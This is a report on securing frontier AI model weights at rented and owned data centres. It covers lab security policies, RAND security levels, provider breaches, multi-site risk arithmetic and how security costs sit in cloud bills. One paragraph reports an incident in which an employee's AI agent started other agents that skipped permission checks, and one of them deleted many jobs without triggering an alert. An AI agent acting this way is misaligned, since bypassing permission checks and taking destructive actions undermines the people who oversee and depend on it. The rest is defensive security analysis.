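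The policy does not appear to mention cloud providers as a threat, and one passage could exclude them. It recommends that security for models capable of automating AI research should stop the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies bound by such a regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. Google hosts Claude and builds a rival model. If Google joined such a regime, a lab could follow the recommendation without protecting its weights from Google.

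This would make sense if the regime included strong checks on theft. But a technician at a member company might act alone, so a lab would still need controls at the site.

Most of the detail has moved to risk reports, which Anthropic says it will publish every three to six months. When a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises either to keep doing what the report describes or to track and report noteworthy changes. An assessor should therefore read the latest risk report together with the policy and compare it with the previous report. Anthropic addresses California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so the text the state can enforce may differ from the policy.

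Two provisions of Anthropic's policy could produce useful evidence about providers. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, must review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with it. An assessor could ask whether the officer reviewed the contracts with AWS and SpaceX, and what the officer concluded about insiders at those providers. An outside party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. This check covers only procedures, so a clean result would not show that the weights were safe.

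### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its second risk report in mid-August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report's security content, describes an appendix on protecting the weights. According to the post, the ASL-3 protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate espionage, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use new chains of zero-days. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, currently met that higher standard.

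This is a clear admission about state attackers, but it is still unclear whether an attack by a team of Amazon employees acting on orders would be in scope. It could count as corporate espionage, which is in scope, or as the work of sophisticated insiders, which is not.

Anthropic also gave three reasons why protecting the weights is likely to get harder. It is adding computing capacity at providers "at uneven security maturity", which gives attackers more places to try. AI models are improving faster than defences, which helps attackers. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as Anthropic closes off other ways of copying or misusing its models. The first reason supports Habryka's first premise because it shows that Anthropic does not regard its providers as equally secure, although Anthropic does not say in the blog post which ones it considers weaker.

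The table groups the appendix's ten controls by the attack each makes harder. The last column is an inference from how such controls normally work, since Anthropic has not published their settings.

| Controls | Attack they make harder | Likely effect on a provider insider |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by two people, hardware security keys, approved devices, hourly login for powerful cloud accounts | Misuse of an Anthropic account | Small, because someone at the machine may not need an account |
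| Only approved software may run | Installing malicious programs | Small, unless the rule also covers the provider's own software |
| Limits on where cloud storage may be located | Copying weights to an unapproved place | Fewer sites to attack, but no protection at approved ones |
| Separated networks, and refusal of powerful commands from unapproved locations | Moving through the network or giving commands remotely | Some protection against remote access, little against physical access |
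| Egress limits | Copying the weights quickly over the network | Depends on who runs the equipment |
| Central monitoring for unusual activity | Going unnoticed | Depends on whether Anthropic receives the provider's logs |

Most of these controls protect against someone who has taken over an Anthropic employee's account or computer. That is a common way to steal data, so they are worth having. None of them, as described, clearly limits what a provider's technician can do to a machine. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which, so outsiders can't tell whether the missing text concerns providers.

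Anthropic's earlier plans had the same emphasis. In October 2024, it published a non-binding list of the security measures it intended to use for ASL-3. The cloud security item dealt with mistakes in Anthropic's own settings. The physical security item covered searches for listening devices and intruders but did not mention a provider's staff or buildings.

The August report also described incidents that show how well some controls worked. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to Anthropic's models, including the restricted Claude Mythos Preview. They could reach that model for about two weeks before Anthropic learned of the problem, which it then contained within 90 minutes. Anthropic said nobody had accessed any weights.

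In another incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging that employee's AI use. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs had disappeared, not because of an alert. Neither incident involved a cloud provider stealing weights, but both suggest that an assessor should ask for evidence that monitoring detects problems, not just that it exists.

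The report has two further limits as evidence. Thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that it covers Anthropic's activities only up to July 15, 2026. The report therefore predates the later SpaceX deals and the start of Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft in November. Thezvi also notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have asked for an outside review of the report but had not. Until an outside reviewer sees the redacted parts, readers must rely mainly on Anthropic's own account of its weight security.

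### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version requires a "High" standard of security for models with dangerous capabilities, such as helping novices to make known biological weapons. OpenAI first treated a model as having such capabilities in July 2025. The framework describes the standard in terms of practices such as threat modelling, access controls and independent audits. It does not appear to list the attackers these practices should stop, or to specify whether a cloud provider's employees count as insiders.

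A promise like this is hard to break and hard to test. OpenAI could follow every listed practice, and outsiders still couldn't tell whether its weights are safe from a technician at Oracle or Microsoft.

A security promise can also become outdated when a lab changes suppliers. In 2023, OpenAI said that it did not distribute its private weights outside OpenAI and Microsoft. It has since signed contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave and AWS. Running a model on another company's machines may not count as "distributing" it, but readers can no longer tell from the statement which companies' staff can reach the hardware.

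Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is more specific about the strength of protection. The September 2025 version recommends security generally in line with RAND's SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. These recommendations are tied to future capabilities, so they do not show what level Google has reached.

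The framework does not appear to discuss outside cloud providers either. This matters less for Google, because the people who work in its own data centres are its staff or contractors, and RAND's SL3 covers insiders. But Google also rents capacity from SpaceX. If it put Gemini's weights there, it would have to answer the same questions as Anthropic.

| Policy | How it describes the attackers | Does it name provider staff? |
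|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | A list of groups in and out of scope | No; Anthropic and Habryka disagreed about whether "insiders" included them |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | In general terms, with SL4 as an industry recommendation | Apparently not |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | No list; describes security practices | Apparently not |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Through RAND's levels | Apparently not |

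Labs revise these policies often, so an assessor should check for newer versions. Anthropic's 2025 policy was the easiest of the four to challenge because it was the most specific about attackers. Its vaguer replacement has drawn less of this kind of criticism, but that doesn't show that security has improved.

### The December 2026 assessments

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state-backed hackers, including those working for China. Two people familiar with the matter placed both labs at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026: *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed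 Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both labs below SL3 and says experts want stronger safeguards, more government oversight and more investment.

The difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 matters for the risk from provider insiders, because SL3 covers insiders and holds suppliers to the lab's own standard. A lab with excellent defences against criminals could still fall short of SL3 if its provider's technicians have too much access. Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from ASL-3, so meeting ASL-3 does not establish that the company meets RAND's SL3.

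In August, Anthropic put the most capable state attackers out of scope. The rating is consistent with that, so the news is less surprising for Anthropic than the headlines suggest. Outsiders learn more from it about OpenAI, whose framework has no list of attackers to compare with the rating.

Anthropic reportedly objected that RAND had worked without access to its systems. This is a fair criticism, because a reviewer without access can't check many important controls, such as who may change a key policy or whether an alarm goes off during a test transfer. But the objection isn't evidence that the true level is higher. Anthropic could make a stronger case by letting qualified reviewers inspect its systems and publish a rating.

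The published accounts do not appear to separate weaknesses in the labs' own systems from weaknesses at their providers. Faisal says the scale covers every digital or physical route to the weights, which would include the providers' data centres. But this intended scope does not show that anyone inspected an AWS or CoreWeave site, and a reviewer without access to Anthropic's systems is unlikely to have had access to Amazon's.

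If the reviewers looked only at the labs, SL3 is the highest overall rating either lab could claim, and a weak provider would lower it. If they also looked at the providers, the labs may not be able to fix the main problems themselves. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) notes that stronger security could cost the companies a lot, but who would have to do the work and pay for it depends on where the weaknesses are. An assessor should ask for separate ratings of the lab's own systems and each provider's sites, with the date of each inspection and the attackers the reviewers considered.

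## Choosing between rented and owned facilities

Given the security reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, each lab can either press its cloud providers to improve the sites it rents or move its weights into facilities it controls. "Owned" here means that the developer controls the building and machines and manages the people who maintain them, as Google does at most of its data centres. A campus that a lab leases and an outside company runs falls between rented and owned.

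### The case for renting

Large providers have far more security staff than any lab. RAND suggests a team of about 100 for SL4. Microsoft said in September 2024 that the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on its security overhaul. Most of that work is unrelated to AI, but a lab that rents from Azure gets some of the benefit.

Providers also design their own security hardware, such as AWS's Nitro system, which a lab would need years and a chip design team to copy. They have long experience with state attackers. RAND gives the example of Operation Aurora, a hacking campaign that stole trade secrets from Google and other leading American companies. Google disclosed it in January 2010 and later rebuilt its internal access controls.

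For SL4, RAND recommends a security team that includes at least ten people who have dealt first-hand with capable state attackers, as well as experts who can find important unknown software flaws. Such people are hard to hire. The large cloud providers already employ some, and a lab building its own facility would have to compete for them.

RAND expects most organisations at SL1 and SL2 to do better with standard security products than with their own, because home-made security tends to introduce more flaws than it fixes. From SL3 upwards, it thinks custom work on top of established systems is worth the investment.

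### The case for owning

A lab that owns its facility lets fewer outsiders near the weights. This matters most at SL4, where RAND says third parties should never have access to the weights or to the isolated machines that hold them. At a rented site, the technician who replaces a failed chip is a third party. A renting lab could meet this rule only by sending its own staff to do repairs, which standard cloud service doesn't allow.

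An owner can also redesign the building. It can put the machines in a shielded room, choose cables that carry only a limited amount of data, and ban phones from the floor. A tenant has to ask the provider for each of these changes, and the provider may refuse if a change would disrupt other customers.

The third advantage is a single chain of command. RAND's SL4 measures give the security team a veto over decisions about networks and products, even when the veto costs the company money. A lab's head of security can have that power over the lab's own engineers but not over a landlord's engineers. During an attack, a lab that owns its site can also cut the site's connections without first asking another company.

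Owning a facility reduces the number of outsiders with access to it, but builders, chip makers and repair contractors still come in. The lab has to vet them without a large cloud provider's experience.

### What Microsoft's breaches show about providers

Three of the best-documented cases involve Microsoft, OpenAI's main cloud provider for years.

In May 2023, a hacking group linked to China began reading email that Microsoft hosted. The group had obtained a signing key, which Microsoft's systems used to issue the digital passes that let people into their accounts, and used it to forge passes. The key dated from 2016 and was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let the forged passes work for business and government email too. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary.

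The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts that investigated major incidents for the US government, concluded in an April 2024 report that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021, after a replacement caused an outage, and it lacked safeguards that other large providers had. The US State Department noticed the intrusion first, using detailed logs that it had paid extra for. Microsoft never established how or when the group got the key.

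The group took email, and nobody has reported that it tried to reach OpenAI's weights, which were also on Microsoft's cloud. The security company Wiz argued that the key could have opened other applications, which Microsoft dismissed as speculative. A provider can therefore lose a powerful secret without noticing, and that one secret can open accounts in many buildings at once. But the case isn't evidence that the same key would have decrypted weights whose encryption key the lab held elsewhere.

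The second intrusion began in November 2023 and became public in January 2024. Hackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service guessed the password of an old Microsoft test account that had no two-factor authentication. They used the account to reach an application with broad permissions in Microsoft's corporate network, which let them read the email of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. In March, Microsoft said the hackers had used information they found to get into some of its source code and internal systems. It had found no evidence that they broke into the systems it hosts for customers.

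This was a breach of Microsoft's corporate systems more than of its cloud, so it is little evidence of whether the hackers could have copied weights from an Azure data centre. But some of the emails contained passwords and keys that customers had shared with Microsoft. A lab should therefore assume that state attackers may read its correspondence with a provider, and should not include keys or details of its defences. The case also shows that a leading intelligence agency will use a simple method if one works, so a provider with excellent hardware can still be breached through a forgotten account.

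In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The engineers could not log in, so Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, entered commands for them. Many escorts lacked the skill to recognise a harmful command. The arrangement had lasted nearly a decade, and a former chief information officer of the department said he had not known about it. Within days, Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China for this work.

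ProPublica did not report any theft, and the systems held defence data, not a lab's weights. For a lab, the case is mainly a warning that requiring two people to be present gives little protection if one of them can't follow what the other is doing. The case also suggests that even a very large customer with strict rules can misunderstand who maintains its systems.

These cases don't prove that Microsoft is the least secure provider. The US government investigated one case in unusual depth, and no comparable public review exists for AWS, Google Cloud or CoreWeave. A newer provider may also have a clean record only because it has had less time to suffer or detect a breach.

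### Breaches at smaller AI providers in 2026

*Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier et al., 2026) lists several breaches from the last weeks of November. The victims included the US Air Force's Cloud One platform and two AI infrastructure companies, Lightning AI and Fireworks. The breach at Fireworks also affected its customers Cursor, Notion and Uber.

The list describes each breach in one line and doesn't mention weights. Fireworks mostly runs models whose weights are already public, so a thief there would not normally find a frontier lab's private model. The breaches are still relevant to labs that rent from smaller companies. Nanos and colleagues argue that specialist AI clouds and companies that run models for others have become targets because Anthropic has made it harder to copy its models by querying them. If they are right, a lab that blocks one way of copying its models makes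 attacks on its least experienced suppliers more likely.

### What the Google and Meta cases show about owners

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files from the company's network between May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the files totaled more than 2,000 pages. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another.

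His methods were simple. According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted material into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office in the United States. Google discovered the uploads only in late December 2023, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company.

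In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August, the judge overturned the espionage convictions because the evidence did not prove that Ding had intentionally worked with the Chinese government, but let the theft convictions stand. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a sentence of a day less than a year in prison, plus nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

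An engineer at Google stole its intellectual property even though the company owned the buildings and designed many of the chips, so a single chain of command doesn't stop an insider. His thefts were described in evidence as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A more careful employee might have avoided detection for longer.

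The case is much less informative about weights. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) describes the material as hundreds of documents on AI chip technology, and no published account says that Ding took a model. Assuming 100 kilobytes per page, 2,000 pages would come to 200 megabytes, one ten-thousandth the size of a 2-terabyte model. Alarms for large transfers would probably miss that little data spread over 11 months, but could catch someone copying the whole model.

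Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a company can keep weights on a few secured servers, while know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Engineers often need chip documents for ordinary work but rarely need to copy a full set of weights. Google could therefore have protected Gemini's weights much better than its chip designs, although the Ding case is not evidence that it did.

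The best-known leak of weights from an owner of data centres involved Meta's LLaMA models. Meta gave the models to approved outside researchers in early 2023, and the weights appeared online about a week after the launch. Meta's control of its own buildings did not prevent the leak, because it had given copies to people outside the company.

None of these cases involved someone taking weights out of a data centre, rented or owned. They are too few, and too dependent on what companies chose to disclose, to give a failure rate for either arrangement. They are most useful as a list of weaknesses to check for: shared keys, forgotten accounts, supervisors who can't judge the work, slow detection and copies that leave the building.

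### The arithmetic of several sites

The number of sites that hold the weights can matter as much as who owns them, because a thief needs only one copy. If site *i* has a chance *pᵢ* of being compromised in a year and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one site is compromised is 1 − (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*)…(1 − *pₙ*).

All the inputs in this table are invented. Each site holds a full copy of the same weights.

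| Scenario | Chance of at least one compromise in a year |
|---|---|
| Five independent sites at 2% each | 9.6% |
| Four independent sites at 2% and one at 10% | 17.0% |
| Five sites at 2% each, with half of each site's risk coming from one shared cause | 5.9% |
| Five sites at 2% each, with all the risk coming from one shared cause | 2.0% |
| Five independent sites at 2% plus a new, better-protected site at 1% | 10.5% |

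In the first row, the chance that all five sites stay secure for a year is 0.98⁵, or 90.4 percent, so the chance of at least one compromise is 9.6 percent. Over five years at the same rates, that chance rises to about 40 percent. In the second row, cutting the weak site's risk to 2 percent would lower the total from 17 to 9.6 percent, while halving the risk at all four stronger sites would lower it only to 13.5 percent. A lab with a limited budget should therefore usually start with its weakest site.

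The third and fourth rows show the effect of correlation. Sites are correlated when one event, such as a stolen provider key or a flaw in the lab's own software, can compromise several of them. If each site's risk stays at 2 percent, correlation lowers the chance of at least one theft, because the failures happen together instead of in separate years.

That lower figure is right only if the 2 percent already includes the shared cause. Someone who inspects five buildings separately may leave out the login system they all use, and that risk then adds to the 9.6 percent. A shared failure can also do more damage, since it may expose different models at every site at once. Spreading sites across several providers reduces this danger but means more staff and systems to check.

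The risk also depends on what each site holds. If only two of the five sites hold the lab's newest model, the chance of losing that model is 1 − 0.98², or about 4 percent, while the chance of losing at least one model is still 9.6 percent. If the site with a 10 percent risk holds only an old model that rivals have surpassed, a theft there would matter less. An encrypted backup whose key is stored elsewhere also carries less risk than a running copy. A lab can lower the risk to its most valuable weights without closing any sites by keeping those weights at fewer of them.

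The last row shows that building a new campus, even a very secure one, adds to a lab's total risk as long as the lab keeps the same weights at all its old sites. Owning a building reduces this risk only if the lab moves copies there and deletes them from the old sites.

### What SL4 and SL5 demand

The two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, require changes to the building, the hardware and the staff. The table gives the main measures RAND lists for each. SL5 also includes everything in SL4.

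| | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Building | At least a separate room for the lab's hardware, away from windows and thin shared walls; human guards and digital systems on every route in | Several armed guards at all times; protection equivalent to that for top-secret US intelligence |
| Hardware | Confidential computing that withstands physical attack; audits of all hardware, including GPUs and network cards; limits on outgoing data built into the equipment | A completely isolated network, or special devices that run the model but can never release its weights; mathematical proof that key components work correctly |
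| Staff | No third parties near the weights; checks comparable to those for people who handle US nuclear weapons | Nobody works on the machines alone, whatever their rank |
| Independent layers of defence | Four | Eight |

The SL4 limit on outgoing data is far too strict for a busy commercial site to accept easily. RAND suggests, as an example, that a protected group of machines send out no more than 5 percent of the size of the weights in a year. For a hypothetical 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 3.2 kilobytes a second. At four bytes per token, the whole group could send out only about 800 tokens a second.

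A lab could divide its machines into many protected groups, each with its own limit on outgoing data. But every group holds the same weights, so a thief who controlled 20 groups could take a different 5 percent from each and assemble the full model within a year. RAND says setting the right limit needs more research. Its experts also disagreed about the idea itself, and some thought such limits would severely harm legitimate use.

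At SL5, RAND allows no more than 50 gigabytes a month to leave the isolated network in any form. That limit could work for training and research but not for a public chatbot. For public use, RAND proposes devices that answer requests but can never output the weights, though it knew of no such device in 2024.

### How long the work would take

RAND estimates that the necessary measures could take five years to put in place, according to the trade news site SecurityWeek. Counting from the publication of RAND's study in 2024, they would be in place in 2029 at the earliest, which is close to the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029.

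Labs still need much stronger security. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Her estimate and the December 2026 ratings are both rough, but together they suggest slow progress in the year and a half between them.

The task force wants labs to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but doesn't expect them to run at SL5 all the time. Thiergart and colleagues therefore focus their draft standard on things a lab can't buy at short notice.

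The draft's building requirements adapt US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Any machine with a network path to the protected models has to be in a "Red Zone", an enclosure with no gaps in its walls, floor or ceiling. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind someone else. Shielding stops radio signals from escaping, and filters on the power supply prevent spies from learning anything from changes in the current. The racks that hold the weights need their own shielding, strong enough to cut a signal's power by a factor of ten billion.

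Each set of machines with direct access to the weights must stay within one facility, and nothing in the protected network may connect to the outside world. Large transfers between sites must travel on encrypted disks. According to the draft, this may make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites, which labs increasingly want to do. The task force has not decided whether any long-distance link could be secure enough.

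AI chips need to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the server or opens the case. Chip designers have to include these protections before manufacturing begins, so a lab that requests them after the chips are on sale is too late. The draft also calls for buyers to test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery.

Only people with the highest of five internal clearance levels may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including a supplier's technicians, needs a continuous escort. The clearance process relies on background forms and interviews that a private company can lawfully use. The task force doubts that this is enough against a determined state and suggests that labs may need government help with vetting.

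The draft is an incomplete first version. Its contributors include security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI and the head of security at Fluidstack, which helps run Anthropic's dedicated facilities. The contributors don't necessarily endorse every measure. The draft is meant for labs whose models are close to automating AI research, when most of a model's value may come from use inside the company. A lab could then keep such a model in an isolated facility and sell access to weaker models from ordinary sites.

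### Why a tenant cannot do this alone

A lab that rents its facilities controls its own software, keys and employees, but most of the measures above involve other companies' buildings, chips and staff. The landlord would have to build the shielded rooms, ideally during construction. The chip maker would have to add security features to products it sells to many customers. The provider would have to put its technicians through the lab's checks and accept that some could no longer enter the building.

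Cloud providers have reason to refuse stricter security measures, because slower repairs and frequent inspections make machines less available, and a separate room prevents the provider from moving spare capacity between customers. Industry standards generally don't require these measures either. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that current data centre standards rarely require enough control of radio and other emissions, except at classified sites.

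Anthropic's minimum commitments to Amazon and Google are so large that either provider might build a special facility to keep its business. A smaller lab would struggle to get the same terms. Even Anthropic would depend on chip makers' schedules, and no private contract lets a company investigate its staff as a government can.

Common standards could help tenants because many customers would then ask for the same requirements. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft on AI data centres, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). The draft divides security work between data centre operators, tenants and model owners, with the most emphasis on operators. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the guidance could end up in government purchasing rules and private contracts. A NIST workshop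 the same month included talks on the task force's SL5 draft and on an SL3 standard from RAND (NIST, 2026). An agreed SL3 standard would probably be more useful to most labs in the short term than an SL5 one, since it is not clear that they have reached SL3.

### Three ways to get a more secure site

A lab that wants to go beyond SL3 has three broad options. No public source gives a price for the extra security in any of them, so the comparison relies on a few related projects and rough judgement.

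In a **dedicated zone**, the provider sets aside a building or part of one, builds it to the lab's requirements and runs it. Governments have bought this kind of service for years. The CIA gave AWS a ten-year contract worth $600 million in 2013, and the agency's separate cloud region opened the following year. In November 2025, Amazon said it would spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and computing capacity for US government customers, including classified regions. That comes to about $38 billion per gigawatt, but the figure covers whole data centres and does not separate out the cost of security.

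This option lets the lab keep using the provider's expertise and is probably the quickest if a suitable building already exists. Its main weakness is that the provider's staff still run the site. To meet RAND's SL4 rule on third parties, the lab would have to take over work inside the protected area, or treat a small group of the provider's technicians as its own staff and vet them to the same standard.

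A lab that builds its own campus chooses the site, the design and the people who enter. An ordinary campus can take less than two years. TeraWulf, for example, expects to deliver its Kentucky campus to Anthropic about a year and a half after announcing the lease. Shielding, custom cabling and staff checks would add time, and the chips' security features could take longer than the building. If the lab leaves daily operations to a partner, as Anthropic does at its dedicated facilities, it gives up some of its control.

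A remote campus also has to be staffed, and Thiergart said in her talk that few frontier engineers would move to the desert to work beside the machines. The task force's draft would let them work from secure rooms in cities such as San Francisco, connected to the campus by encrypted links. Those rooms would need the same protection as other Red Zones, so each one would add cost and give attackers another target.

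In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, argues that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. Nevo proposes starting with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train new ones. The government would then build full-scale SL5 data centres for tens of billions of dollars, own them, and run them in partnership with companies, much as the US Department of Energy does with its national laboratories.

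Nevo gives two reasons why companies won't do this without government support. A lab bears only part of the harm if an enemy steals or tampers with its model, so it has too little reason to pay for protection. It also risks falling behind competitors that spend less on security. A government can change both incentives. It also offers intelligence on planned attacks and test break-ins by its own hackers, which no provider sells.

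In a government-owned data centre, the lab would again be a tenant and would give up control to the government, which could set the rules for entry and possibly for the use of the model. Thiergart also warned that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry and that a large share of its technical staff are not US citizens. Strict government rules could exclude people the lab needs.

| Option | Cost | Likely delay | Control over the site |
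|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated zone at a provider | Premium unknown; the lab may have to pay the provider's costs plus a margin | Perhaps one to two years for SL4 measures, less if a suitable building exists | Shared; provider's staff still present |
| Lab-built campus | Billions of dollars for a large site; security share unknown | Under two years for an ordinary campus; longer for shielding and new chips | Highest, if the lab runs the site itself |
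| Government-owned SL5 sites | Tens of billions of dollars, according to Nevo | Several years, after pilots | Shared with the government, which owns the site |

The delays for the dedicated zone and the government sites are estimates, not published schedules.

A lab can choose different options for different models. It could put its most capable unreleased model in one dedicated zone or campus and continue to serve customers with less sensitive models from ordinary cloud regions. This would cost far less than rebuilding every site, but the lab would have to stop researchers from copying the protected model to more convenient machines. Government help with vetting, threat warnings and test attacks could also make a rented site more secure without new construction.

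## Estimating the security cost inside a cloud bill

The embedded security cost is the part of a lab's cloud bill that covers the provider's security measures. Outsiders can only estimate it, and different methods give very different results.

### What a lab's security budget leaves out

A lab's own security budget covers what its head of security controls, such as the salaries of security engineers, monitoring software and outside testers. It doesn't cover the guards at an AWS building, because Amazon pays them. Amazon counts their wages as a cost of running the building and recovers them through the price of computing. The lab then records the whole bill as a computing cost.

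A cloud bill includes the cost of security measures such as AWS's Nitro security chips, staff who watch the provider's network for intruders, and background checks on technicians. A lab that moved from its own data center to a rented one could therefore report a smaller security budget even if just as many guards protected its weights.

Some of the lab's own security decisions also raise its computing costs. For example, a lab may have to pay for idle capacity to meet SL3's rule against shared machines. If encryption slows a model down, the lab has to rent more chips to do the same work. The lab is unlikely to record either expense as a security cost in its accounts.

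### Who does the work, who pays and who bears the cost

One company can carry out a security measure, another can pay the bill, and a third group can bear the final cost. For example, Amazon arranges for a guard at a site that runs Claude, and Anthropic pays the AWS bill. The cost of the guard could ultimately fall on Anthropic's shareholders, on Anthropic's customers through higher prices, or on Amazon's shareholders if AWS charges too little to cover its costs.

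A cloud provider may pass its security costs on to customers through higher prices, just as a shop may pass on most of a sales tax. How much a seller can pass on depends largely on how badly buyers need the product. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic has at times wanted more computing than cloud providers would supply. A provider with more orders than machines can usually pass its security costs on.

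A discount doesn't necessarily change who bears the cost of security, because large customers rarely pay the list price. The provider bears part of the cost only if the discounted price is below what it spends to supply the computing. Cloud credits, which are vouchers for a provider's own services, are more likely to shift the cost. If a provider gives a lab credits and gets nothing in return, the provider bears the cost of everything the lab buys with them, including the data center guards. Usually the provider gets something in return, such as shares or a promise of later purchases.

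Amazon, for example, both invests in Anthropic and sells it cloud services. Nolan (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* that Amazon invested about $8 billion from 2023 and another $5 billion in 2026, and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more. Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over ten years.

Suppose Amazon buys $1 billion of new Anthropic shares and Anthropic spends all of it at AWS. If 3 percent of the bill covers security (an invented rate), Amazon has done $30 million of security work and has its cash back. Because Amazon also holds the new shares, Anthropic's earlier shareholders own a smaller part of the company, and they bear the cost that way. Amazon bears it only to the extent that the shares turn out to be worth less than it paid.

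In an April filing, Amazon valued the Anthropic stake from its first $8 billion investment at roughly $74 billion, according to Nolan. Even if Amazon invests the full $33 billion and Anthropic spends all of it at AWS, that would cover less than a third of what Anthropic has committed to spend there. The rest has to come from customers, other investors or lenders.

Supplier finance can also take the form of debt. Rijo explains that Broadcom's notes for Anthropic's chip rent never pay out cash. They replace the rent that Anthropic owes Broadcom, and the debt accrues 9 percent annual interest, compounded quarterly. If Anthropic left $10 million of rent unpaid for five years, it would owe about $15.6 million. Unless it defaults, Anthropic still pays for any protection built into the chips, but later and with interest.

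### Does the provider "pay for" the lab's security?

A cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft pays the guards and buys the security equipment, but it sets its prices to recover those costs and make a profit. The common claim that the provider pays for much of a lab's security is therefore misleading if it suggests that the lab gets the protection free.

In a few situations, a cloud provider may absorb some of the security cost itself. It may sell below cost to win an important customer, or give out credits for little in return. It may also have to improve its security partway through a fixed-price contract, for example after a breach. Unless the contract lets it raise the price, its shareholders bear that expense until renewal. By contrast, OpenAI has to pay for any stricter protection it requests from CoreWeave.

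When a business uses Claude through a managed model service such as Amazon Bedrock, the business's payment covers Amazon's costs of running and protecting that copy of the model. The security cost may therefore never appear in Anthropic's computing bill, even though it protects Anthropic's weights.

In a budget comparison, it is more accurate to say that the provider does the security work and the lab pays for it through its cloud bill. Determining who ultimately bears the cost requires examining each deal separately.

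### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

Anthropic's prospectus reports expenses by broad type. The amounts below are for the first half of 2026. The computing figure comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and the personnel and sales figures come from Franzen. The last amount is what remains of about $17 billion in operating expenses after subtracting the other amounts. The right-hand column is inferred from how companies normally keep accounts.

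| Expense line | Amount | Security spending it could contain |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | $8.945 billion | The providers' guards, hardware protection, network defence and staff; computers for Anthropic's own monitoring |
| Personnel | $3.15 billion | Pay for Anthropic's security staff |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | $3.17 billion | Possibly some protection on managed model services, if the line includes payments to the clouds that sell Claude |
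| Everything else | About $1.7 billion | Security software, outside testers, office guards |

Anthropic does not appear to disclose how much it spends on any of these lines to protect its weights. The only security spending it seems to have published is for its executives. Lin (2026), in *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*, reports that the company spent $2.75 million in 2025 protecting Amodei, its chief executive, and $1.29 million protecting Daniela Amodei, its president. It spent another $97,055 on private flights that it said Dario Amodei's security programme required.

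These figures are a poor guide to the rest of the budget because they are reported as part of the executives' pay and cover bodyguards, home security and drivers, not data centres. Lin also quotes Anthropic's statement to investors that it has experienced "attempts to obtain confidential information through physical or digital means". Anthropic apparently did not tell them how much it spends on defending against such attempts.

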